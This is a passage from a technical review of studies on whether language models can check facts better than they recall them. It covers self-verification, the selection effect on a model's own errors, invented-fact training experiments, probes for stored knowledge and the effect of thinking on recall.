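Before these tests, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models to propose an answer and then state whether it was true or false, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They call the probability a model assigns to "true" P(True). Their models had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and the tasks included TriviaQA, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming.

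P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that verification seemed to improve faster than generation as models grew. Showing a model many of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped.

This result is compatible with a gap near zero because the two studies measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues reported accuracy only on the questions where the model's answer had a P(True) above 0.5, whereas Song and colleagues kept the top fifth of the answers to every question. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right every time and another 50 wrong every time, and its checker scores the right answers high and the wrong ones low. Under the first method, accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent because the questions the model fails are dropped. Under the second, it stays at 50 per cent because those questions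 are kept and the checker has only wrong answers to choose from.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly, and this worked well on trivia. Some of P(True)'s success could therefore come from the question alone. Like the familiarity signals described earlier, that part can't help a model choose between two answers to the same question.

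A year later, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) reported that even the best models of the time often contradicted themselves when they first gave an answer and then judged it. Fine-tuning models to be more consistent, which required no labelled data, also improved their answers, their judgements or both across six tasks. Such contradictions show that a model's verdict doesn't simply repeat its recalled answer, but they don't show which of the two is right. A model can also be consistent about a false belief.

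### Newer models

Lu and colleagues tested newer models, including the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which learned to reason at length before answering. Both the answering and the checking model reasoned in writing. They measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the answers the checker accepted minus the accuracy of all answers. Because they pooled the answers to all questions, a checker can also raise this measure by spotting questions that the answering model tends to fail.

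Even so, models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a check by another model of the same family, and most from a check by a model of a different family. Better problem solvers did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. In the two Qwen families where the researchers could compare models before and after reasoning training, the training made models accept their own errors more often and gain less from checking themselves.

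One reason may be that these models already check their answers while they reason. Lu and colleagues searched the written reasoning for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already looked for mistakes, fewer are left to find in a second check. However, the phrases don't prove that the model really checked, and the model families also differ in other ways.

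The study's knowledge tests, which showed the smaller gains, used multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and social science. Lu and colleagues reason that checking such an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. But picking an option is already a form of recognition, so the study provides little evidence about a model that has to produce a name without options. The study also tested only models from 2025 or earlier with at most 72 billion parameters, and larger current systems may behave differently.

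### Why a model's own errors are hard to reject

When a model checks its own answers, there is a selection effect. The wrong answers it gives are ones it found plausible, so a checker with the same weights is likely to find them plausible too. Kadavath and colleagues remarked that models have more difficulty judging their own answers than other answers because they tend to find their own more plausible.

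One can state the condition for the effect exactly. Suppose a question has n possible wrong answers. Let qᵢ be the share of the model's errors that consist of answer i, and aᵢ the probability that the checker accepts that answer. The checker then accepts the model's own errors at a rate of Σqᵢaᵢ, and random errors at a rate of Σaᵢ/n. The difference between the two rates is

n × Cov(q, a),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if q and a tend to be high for the same answers. So a model's own errors are harder to reject than random ones whenever the checker leans towards the answers that the answerer tends to give. A checker that judges by recall probability always does, which is why it accepted the false answer F in the earlier example. Multiplication doesn't, because it rejects a wrong pair of factors however often somebody proposes it.

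#### Replacing the errors

If the selection effect is at work, choosing should become much easier when other false answers replace the model's own errors. Jiang and colleagues made this change on TriviaQA, replacing each wrong answer with the right answer to a different question. Choosing then beat generating by a large margin. On the school problems, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100, and choosing improved there too.

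The TriviaQA result also rules out the explanation that the original lack of gains occurred because the models had no room to improve. Choosing can beat generating only on questions where the model gave both right and wrong answers, so a large margin means there were many such questions.

The experiment has a weakness as evidence for the selection effect, though. A right answer borrowed from another question may be a date when the question asks for a person, so a model can reject it without knowing anything about the fact. A fairer test would use false answers of the right kind that the model rarely gives. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the margin comes from removing the model's most common errors and how much from adding absurd ones.

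West, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Generative AI Paradox* that the difficulty of the wrong options can greatly affect how well a model picks the right one. When GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of a news article, it always succeeded if the wrong summaries were about unrelated subjects, but only 19 per cent of the time if they contained subtle mistakes. People did well in both cases. GPT-4 was given the article, so the experiment did not test memory, and subtle mistakes are not the same as a model's own mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that a score for how well a model recognises right answers means little without a description of the wrong ones.

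#### Changing who checks

The selection effect also predicts that a checker will be more lenient towards errors that resemble its own. Lu and colleagues compared the text of solutions that pairs of models wrote for the same problems. The more similar the solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Among 108 pairings of models from different families, the gain from checking fell significantly as similarity rose. They averaged over all nine tests, so the pattern may come more from reasoning problems than from factual questions.

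In a similar comparison, Song and colleagues kept the checker fixed and varied the model that gave the answers. The gap shrank as the answering model became more capable, which they attribute to its errors being harder to detect. This fits a broader version of the effect, in which a capable model has already avoided the mistakes that a checker could easily catch.

#### Training on answers that pass

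Song and colleagues then trained models on the school-problem answers that the models themselves had approved, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more accurate on a single attempt, but their answers became less varied. With many attempts at each problem, they solved fewer problems than before, which suggests that some rare right answers had disappeared.

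To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's verdicts with the true ones, and the loss of variety stopped. When they used a larger model as the checker, the loss returned. They conclude that on some problems the model settles on a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The selection effect would lead us to expect this, but training adds a further harm by making the same error more likely next time.

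#### What the effect leaves unexplained

The selection effect alone does not explain the result on trivia. A model's errors in mathematics are also errors that it found plausible, so the effect should also have wiped out the gains on school problems, yet the Qwen-2 models gained between 2.4 and 5.3 points there with the same one-word check. Written working gives the checker something to examine besides the plausibility of the answer, and so does a sudoku grid if the model can apply the rules. When the answer is a bare name, the checker has little to go on besides plausibility, and the selection effect means that the wrong answers it sees are mostly ones the model already found plausible.

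The results also don't support Song and colleagues' framing of their hypothesis, in which a model either knows a fact or doesn't. The swapped answers on TriviaQA showed that models often answer the same question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. In these cases the fact may well be in the weights, unless the right answers were lucky guesses. Even so, the model's check doesn't favour the right answer.

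None of these experiments can detect a fact that the model would recognise but never produces. If the right answer is missing from all 128 attempts, the checker is never given it, and the question adds nothing to the gap even if the fact is in the weights. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers themselves, so their finding that models can judge claims about facts they can't yet recall is compatible with a gap of zero.

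## When the answer to be checked comes from outside

A user who asks a model whether a basketball game ended 102–98 supplies the answer to be checked. The model may never have produced that score, and if the score is wrong, the mistake is the user's. Davidson and colleagues mostly studied this situation, where people use a model much like a search engine. They found that models often check facts better than they recall them, whereas Song and colleagues found almost no gain when models checked their own trivia answers. The wrong answers came from different sources in the two studies, but the studies also used different facts and measured the gap between checking and recall differently.

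### Scoring recall and checking

Davidson and colleagues score recall as the average probability that a model gives the right answer to an open question. For checking, let A be the probability that the model accepts a true claim, R the probability that it rejects a false one, and α the proportion of false claims among those that users propose. The score is then

checking score = (1 − α)A + αR.

A model can do well on this score by giving the same verdict every time. Davidson and colleagues therefore also calculate a corrected score, which subtracts max(α, 1 − α), the score a model would get by always giving the better of the two verdicts. They set α to 0.5 in their experiments, so the checking score is the average of A and R, known as balanced accuracy, and the correction subtracts 0.5.

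### Following invented facts through training

Outsiders can't tell how often a real fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories such as medicine and politics. One was that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact had ten paraphrases, which made 1,500 training sentences, and the training data didn't include the test questions. The researchers trained a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After each pass through the sentences, they asked each model what the cure was and whether Hoibalbali was the cure. The second question had two forms, one asking whether the answer was correct and the other whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "True" would be right only half the time.

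Early in training, models in all four families and at both sizes were better at checking facts than recalling them. This gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, although the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. Developers could not have spotted the gap from the training loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, because the loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

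Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' recall of the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off. It stayed higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts. A model that accepts a fact it cannot produce may therefore have been able to produce it earlier.

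In the last stage, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences with new answers. The models then recalled only the new answers but still accepted the old ones, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. They point out that the models were never trained on text saying the old answers were wrong. Accepting both answers may even be reasonable for some of the facts. A sentence that begins "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is" allows for a second cure, unlike a sentence about somebody's birthplace, which has only one correct answer.

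The choice of false claims limits what these experiments show about checking. The false claims in the study's appendix pair an invented answer with a real question, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases so that the right verdict would be certain. But a model can reject this claim because it knows how doctors treat malaria, without knowing which invented disease Hoibalbali cures. A stricter test would propose the cure for one invented disease as the cure for another. Without that test, a model's early success might mean only that it had learned to accept claims that combine the invented names.

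### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 on real events from 2002 to 2024. They used closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which the media cover heavily, scores from the NBA basketball league, which get less coverage, and winning numbers from the Mega Millions lottery, which get very little. For each event they asked the model an open question and had it judge one true and one false claim. False index values were off by up to 2 per cent and false basketball scores by 1 to 10 points. False lottery results had two of the five main numbers changed.

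For events with the least coverage, models could neither recall nor check the facts. With more coverage they could check them, and with more still they could do both. This order matches the one in the training experiments, although Davidson and colleagues inferred coverage from the topic and the year and could not measure it. In each topic, models did better on recent events than on older ones. They could both recall and check facts from earlier years in topics with more coverage, but never fully managed both for lottery numbers.

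The tests count an open answer as right only if it is complete, but partial knowledge can be enough to reject a false claim. A model that remembers only which team won can reject any score that makes the other team the winner. One that knows the index to within half a per cent can't state its closing value, but it can reject many false values. Like the idealised birthday checker described earlier, such a model recognises more than it recalls because it has stored only part of the fact.

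Refusals also widen the gap. The GPT 5.4 models and the largest Gemini model declined some open questions, for which they received no credit, but no model declined a yes/no question. The smallest GPT 5.4 model declined most open questions on the less-covered topics. Not every verdict came from memory, either. The largest Gemini model accepted one set of lottery numbers from 2002 on the grounds that exact statements in such prompts often match the data set they came from. In another reply, it judged a similarly specific set to be probably fabricated.

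### A dispute over a basketball score

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the advantage of checking with two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the final score of an NBA game from 2013. Alice is right. On games from this period, GPT 5.4 recalled the score with a probability of 0.50, accepted true scores with a probability of 0.80 and rejected false ones with a probability of 0.88. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a user who has the model check both scores will usually find that Alice is right. Their percentages match products of the acceptance and rejection rates:

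| Scores the model accepts | Calculation | Product | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's | 0.80 × 0.88 | 0.704 | 70% |
| Only Bob's | 0.20 × 0.12 | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| Both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 0.096 | 10% |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 0.176 | 17.6% |

Multiplying the rates assumes that the model's verdicts on Alice's and Bob's scores are independent. That is doubtful, because a model that has learned the score of a game will tend to judge both claims correctly. Without the assumption, the chance that the model accepts both scores could be anything from 0 to 12 per cent. The chance that it accepts only Alice's is then between 68 and 80 per cent, and the chance that it accepts only Bob's is between 0 and 12 per cent. Alice's lead over Bob is 68 percentage points in every case, so the conclusion about who wins does not depend on the assumption.

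The balanced accuracy in this example is (0.80 + 0.88)/2 = 0.84, but it isn't comparable with the 0.50 for recall, because guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right and almost no open ones. A model that knows the scores of half the games and nothing about the rest would have a recall of 0.50. On yes/no questions it would get the half it knows right and, by guessing, half of the others, which gives 0.75. Most of the difference between 0.50 and 0.84 could therefore arise without the model recognising any score it can't recall.

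The correction for guessing reduces 0.84 to 0.34, but that figure can't be compared directly with recall either, since its maximum is 0.50 and the maximum for recall is 1. Doubling it puts both on the same scale and gives 0.68. The same number comes from subtracting the rate at which the model accepts false claims from the rate at which it accepts true ones, 0.80 − 0.12. To see why this is a fair comparison, suppose that a model knows a proportion k of the facts and says yes to a proportion y of all claims about the others, whether or not they are true. Then

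true claims accepted − false claims accepted = [k + (1 − k)y] − (1 − k)y = k.

The difference equals the proportion of facts the model knows, however strongly it leans towards yes.

On this scale, GPT 5.4 scores 0.68 for checking and 0.50 for recall, so a gap of 0.18 remains. The gap may reflect partial knowledge, such as knowing who won, and may also be partly chance. The margins that Davidson and colleagues give for the three rates (0.07, 0.06 and 0.05) match one standard error for 50 games, the number they sampled per year. If the errors in the three rates are independent, the gap is a little less than twice its standard error.

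### Size, reasoning effort and agreement bias

The same comparison leads to a different conclusion about the commercial models as a whole. The table gives their averages over the three topics at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column is the proportion of true claims accepted minus the proportion of false claims accepted, calculated from the rates that Davidson and colleagues report.

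| Model | Recall | True accepted | False rejected | Balanced accuracy | Acceptance difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

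Davidson and colleagues subtract recall from balanced accuracy and find a gap in all six models. The largest gap, 0.39, is for GPT 5.4 nano, although it checks facts worse than chance. In the other five models, the acceptance difference is within 0.05 of recall, so on average these five models show no clear sign of recognising more facts than they recall. There may still be a gap for particular facts, as there seems to be for the 2013 games. A model may also recall the exact closing value of the index and still accept a false value close to it, which would offset such gaps in the average.

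The smaller models in each family are distilled, meaning they are trained to imitate a larger model. Davidson and colleagues found that the gap, as they measure it, widens with distillation. The smaller models rarely recalled a fact that the largest model in the family had missed. In the Gemini family, they were also more inclined to accept claims. The largest model accepted true claims and rejected false ones about equally often, while the smallest accepted 78 per cent of true claims and rejected only 56 per cent of false ones. For the GPT 5.4 models, the difference between these two rates, called agreement bias, was about 0.2 at every size.

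How much this bias matters depends on how many of the users' claims are false. If half are false, GPT 5.4 gives the right verdict 73 per cent of the time. If only one in ten is false, it is right 80 per cent of the time, while a model that accepted every claim would be right 90 per cent of the time. GPT 5.4 is still the better choice for someone who mainly wants to catch mistakes, because it rejects 64 per cent of the false claims and the other model would reject none.

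Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left recall almost unchanged in every model. It mostly changed how readily the models accepted claims. GPT 5.4 mini's acceptance of true claims rose from 71 to 91 per cent, but it rejected fewer false claims, down from 54 to 43 per cent. The smallest Gemini model lost its agreement bias but accepted fewer true claims, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63. More reasoning may also have slightly improved the checking, since the acceptance difference rose by 0.03 to 0.09 in the two larger models of each family.

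Some false claims are harder to reject because they are true of another date. To test this, Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a certain position in the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American singles chart, in a given week. Models were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. The odds of rejection were about 42 per cent lower for GPT 5.4 and about 37 per cent lower for Gemini 3 Flash. Davidson and colleagues take this as a trace of the multi-verse state. However, Gemini confused later weeks with the target week about as much as earlier ones, so the models may just be mixing up similar facts. A song that was third last week is also likely to be near third place this week, which makes the false claim nearly true.

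Someone who distrusts one model's verdict might ask a model from another company. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false index values 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The factor was 2.3 for basketball and 1.4 for the lottery. Some dates are probably hard for both models, and some false values are very close to the truth, so the overlap need not mean that both learned the same false values. But their agreement is still weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

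### Why trivia showed no gap

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions because its facts are well covered, so checking and recall have both had time to reach their ceiling. This is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy, which ranged from under 7 per cent for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 41 per cent for the largest, leaving recall far from a ceiling on most of the questions.

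The explanation could still hold if nearly every fact were either fully learned or not learned at all. But the larger Qwen-2 models recalled many facts that the smaller ones missed. If facts become recognisable before they become recallable as models grow, as they do during training, at least one of the four sizes should have been able to recognise many facts that it couldn't recall. Song and colleagues' measure might still have missed these facts, because it gives a model no credit for recognising an answer that it never produces.

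Alternatively, the source of the wrong answers could explain the difference. The models in Song and colleagues' study had to reject their own errors, which were already plausible to them, while Davidson and colleagues made up false claims without regard to what each model tended to output. So a model could do well on the outside claims but gain nothing from checking its own answers, even if it used the same knowledge for both.

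#### Evidence on a model's own errors

The closest test of this explanation is in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). For each of 1,929 TriviaQA questions, the model Gemma 3 27B judged its own answer and three wrong answers written by another model, GPT-4o. The prompt called each one "the candidate's answer" and did not identify which was Gemma's own. Gemma accepted 59 per cent of its own wrong answers, 31 per cent of GPT-4o's plausible ones, 11 per cent of those that were clearly wrong but on topic, and 2 per cent of the unrelated ones.

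This is weaker support than it looks, because the answers concerned different sets of questions. Gemma's own wrong answers came only from questions it missed, whereas GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to all the questions, including the many that Gemma could answer. On a larger set of TriviaQA questions, Gemma answered about three-quarters correctly. If the same held here, Gemma could have accepted GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers as often as its own on the questions it missed. The overall rate would still be 31 per cent if it accepted 22 per cent of them on the questions it knew. The lower rate for outside answers may therefore show only that Gemma knew more of the facts involved.

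Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma could catch some of its own mistakes. On the larger set, it rejected 32 per cent of its wrong answers and 2 per cent of its right ones. When it could then answer again, its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. Some of this gain may come from reasoning, since the prompt ruled out reasoning in the first answer but Gemma often reasoned in the second.

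A study of medical images separates a model's own errors from other models' errors more carefully. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models that can read images judge wrong answers from all six, without telling them which model had given each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. These adjustments may not remove the problem in the Gemma experiment, because another model's errors may be on questions the checker would have answered correctly. The models could also look at the image again, whereas a closed-book checker has no source to consult.

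In mathematics, a model sometimes finds another model's errors harder to catch than its own. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's solutions and their own. All three found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, and GPT-5 caught its own errors more often than Gemini's. How hard an error is to catch can evidently depend more on the strength of the model that made it than on whether that model is also the checker.

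How a prompt presents an answer can also matter. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models corrected an error more readily when it appeared to come from someone else than when the same error was in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this "blind spot" at 64.5 per cent across fourteen open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3 per cent. This effect probably doesn't explain the trivia result, because Song and colleagues also gave each answer back to the model in a separate prompt for judging. But it does mean a fair comparison has to present every answer in the same way.

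#### An experiment that would decide

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary a model's exposure to a fact independently of the source of the wrong answer. They could start with the partly trained models from the invented-facts experiment, whose exposure is known. For each fact, a model would judge three answers to the same question: the right answer, a wrong answer that it often gives itself, and a wrong answer of the same kind that it rarely gives but that other models find equally plausible. Each answer would appear in a separate prompt with no hint of its source. If the model accepted its own error more often than the other wrong answer, ignorance of the question could not explain the difference.

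If exposure explains the conflicting results, the advantage of checking over recall should appear and disappear at the same stages of training whether the wrong answer comes from outside or from the model. If the source of the wrong answer explains them, the advantage should be clear with the outside answer at a stage where it is small or absent with the model's own. The same test on Natural Questions would use ordinary models and supply the right answer even when a model never produces it. There, the advantage should stay near zero even with outside wrong answers if exposure is the explanation, but should appear if the source is.

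The acceptance difference would be a suitable measure for this experiment. Davidson and colleagues also define a score for self-checking, though they did not test methods that pick the best of a model's own answers. Their score weights the rejection of wrong answers by how often the model is wrong, then subtracts recall. A model that recalls 30 per cent of the facts and rejects every answer would score 0.70 for checking and appear to have a gap of 0.40. But it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so its acceptance difference would be zero.

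## Facts that a model stores but does not produce

A model can fail a question and answer it correctly a minute later, although its weights haven't changed. Unless the second answer was a lucky guess, the weights contained the fact both times. The answers differed because the text before them was different, or because the model chooses its words partly at random.

Partial knowledge of a fact can be enough to answer a yes/no question about it. A stricter test of whether a model stores the fact is whether anything in the model ranks the right answer above all the wrong answers the model tends to give.

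### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in terms of such rankings. For one question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

Different wordings of the right answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", count as separate correct answers. If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5.

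The value of K depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues compared three scores based on a model's output with one based on its internal activity. The output scores were the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. For the internal score, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity while it processes a question and answer to estimate whether the answer is correct.

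The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. Each model answered every question 1,000 times with some randomness, and another model marked the answers. For 64 per cent of questions, the reference answer was not among the model's answers, so the researchers added it.

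One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B's answers, except the length-adjusted probability.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
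| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model never produced "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, in 1,000 attempts. When asked whether that answer was correct, the model gave it a high score, but it gave "BMW Group" the same score. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But the probe scored every answer below 0.5, so a checker that accepted only answers above that threshold would have rejected them all, including the two correct ones.

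The probe gave a higher average K than any output score for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than the best output score's (0.70 rather than 0.50, for example). The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma, 48 per cent for Mistral and only 14 per cent for Llama. A smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, found a gap of 12.5 per cent.

P(True) was the best output score in every comparison. Asking a model whether a candidate answer is correct can therefore draw on information that isn't reflected in its probability of producing that answer. But part of this advantage comes from the study's design. The researchers added answers that the model hadn't produced in 1,000 attempts, so their probability was nearly always low, but this selection didn't similarly limit their P(True).

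#### Answers that never appeared

For 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. But for 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never produced it. A stricter count, limited to questions where no correct answer appeared and the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, gave 7.2 per cent. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking of n answers has a 1 in n chance of putting the right one first, and the model gave few different answers to some questions.

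Song and colleagues' measure would miss these facts. Gekhman and colleagues show how much they affect accuracy. Taking the most probable word at each step gave the right answer to 21.2 per cent of questions. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the model's own answers raised this to 23.7 per cent, and adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0 per cent. Choosing a right answer whenever the model produced one would have given 44.3 per cent, so the probe also failed to pick out many right answers that the model did produce.

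#### What the probe learns from its labels

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. They mostly used questions the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. They also kept the people, products and other entities in the training questions separate from those in the test.

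The researchers also trained classifiers on the words of the questions and answers alone. When each test question had one correct and one incorrect answer, these classifiers did no better than chance, while the probe judged 64 per cent of the answers correctly. The probe's success therefore depends on the model's internal activity, not on facts the probe learned during its own training.

This doesn't show that a model can check its own answers when asked. The probe learned from labels which patterns of activity go with correct answers, and a prompt doesn't give the model that training. P(True), which measures a prompted check, ranked answers less well than the probe did. A model can contain information about the right answer that affects neither the answer it gives nor its judgment of that answer.

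### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues looked for stored facts without a probe, so they could also test commercial models whose internal activity outsiders can't see. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, then among the strongest. Each model answered every question eight times.

One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of the band Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In one of the two encoding tests described earlier, the researchers have a model continue the opening of the Wikipedia article after the words "along with bassist". In the other, they replace the unfinished sentence with a question. To test knowledge of the fact, they leave out the article and ask about the bassist's name and the band's name, wording each question two ways.

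A model passes a question if more than half of its answers are right, leaving aside those too vague to mark. Calderon and colleagues then apply different rules to the two sets of questions:

- A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tests that include the article.
- A fact is known if the model passes all four questions without it.

They run the encoding tests with thinking turned off, because a model might use thinking, the text it can generate before its final answer, to work out a fact it hasn't stored. They test knowledge with thinking both on and off. Combining the results gives five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each.

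| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 23.1 |

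Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98 per cent of the facts in this test and GPT-5 had encoded 95 per cent. Without thinking, however, they failed to recall 26 and 34 per cent of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. These encoded facts make up about nine-tenths of those that each model failed to produce without thinking.

#### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the encoded rare facts and 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular ones.

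Multiplying these rates shows that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded and could directly recall about 60 per cent of rare facts and 84 per cent of popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60 per cent would have risen only to 63, so most of the gap between rare and popular facts comes from recall. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in training, and Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure to show a stronger pattern.

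#### How much the definitions matter

It is much easier for a fact to count as encoded than as known. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, with or without the article, and the results were independent, it would pass at least one of two encoding tests 99 per cent of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 66 per cent of the time. The gap would look like a large recall problem even though the model did equally well on both kinds of question.

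The example exaggerates the effect, because in practice a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass another. Still, requiring a model to pass every question makes a clear difference. GPT-5 met the full definition of knowing for about 65 per cent of its encoded facts, but it passed both direct questions for 83 per cent. Someone who only asks for Love and Money's bassist would see fewer failures than the profiles suggest.

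Calderon and colleagues chose the strict rule because they think knowing a fact should not depend on how someone asks about it. They also tried other pass marks and found that the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts even when almost every answer had to be right. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the high encoding rates, but this result doesn't remove the difference between passing one test and passing four.

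The article might also help a model infer an answer it hasn't stored. To reduce this risk, the researchers left out facts that seemed easy to guess from the text. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so a weak model can't infer most of the answers from the articles, but a stronger model could infer more.

From the smallest to the largest of the four Gemma 3 models, the share of facts encoded but not directly recalled rose when measured against all the facts, but fell when measured against the facts each model had encoded. It was about 14 per cent of all the facts for the smallest model and 40 per cent for the largest, which had encoded 76 per cent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model bigger doesn't necessarily improve its recall. But larger models in this family both encoded more facts and directly recalled a larger share of those they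 had encoded, rising with size from 6 to 24, 37 and 47 per cent.

All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, and none required several steps of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sources. Davidson and colleagues found that models could neither recall nor check many old lottery results, so it would be wrong to conclude that strong models have stored nearly every published fact.

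### How thinking recovers a fact

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It reduced the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's recall of popular and rare facts from 21 to 12.5 percentage points. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they hadn't recalled directly, but less than 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded.

The second figure is imprecise for the strongest models because they had encoded almost all the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts to recover. GPT-5 mini had about 360, which allows a better comparison. With thinking, it recovered 19 per cent of these and 52 per cent of the encoded facts that it hadn't recalled directly. These figures count only gains, and the models also lost some facts when they thought first.

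Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for the gains:

1. Thinking makes the answers more varied, so the right one is more likely to turn up at least once.
2. The model infers the answer from other facts. For example, Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.
3. Thinking helps the model recall the fact itself.

More variety could make a right answer appear occasionally, but not consistently. In the models trained to think, thinking increased both the number of questions with at least one right answer and the number that the model nearly always got right, so variety can't be the whole explanation for these models. The three larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, found more right answers when told to reason step by step but gave them less consistently. The benefit may depend on training, although the models also differ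 in other ways.

Inference is harder to rule out because it would also work better for encoded facts. A model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Calderon and colleagues prefer the third explanation because recalling a stored fact is simpler than deriving it, especially when the question doesn't need several steps.

Because thinking can improve a model's answers, a test of self-checking should account for it. If a model thinks only before its second answer, as Gemma often did in Kumaran and colleagues' test, a fair comparison would have the model think and answer again without seeing its first answer.

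#### Extra computation

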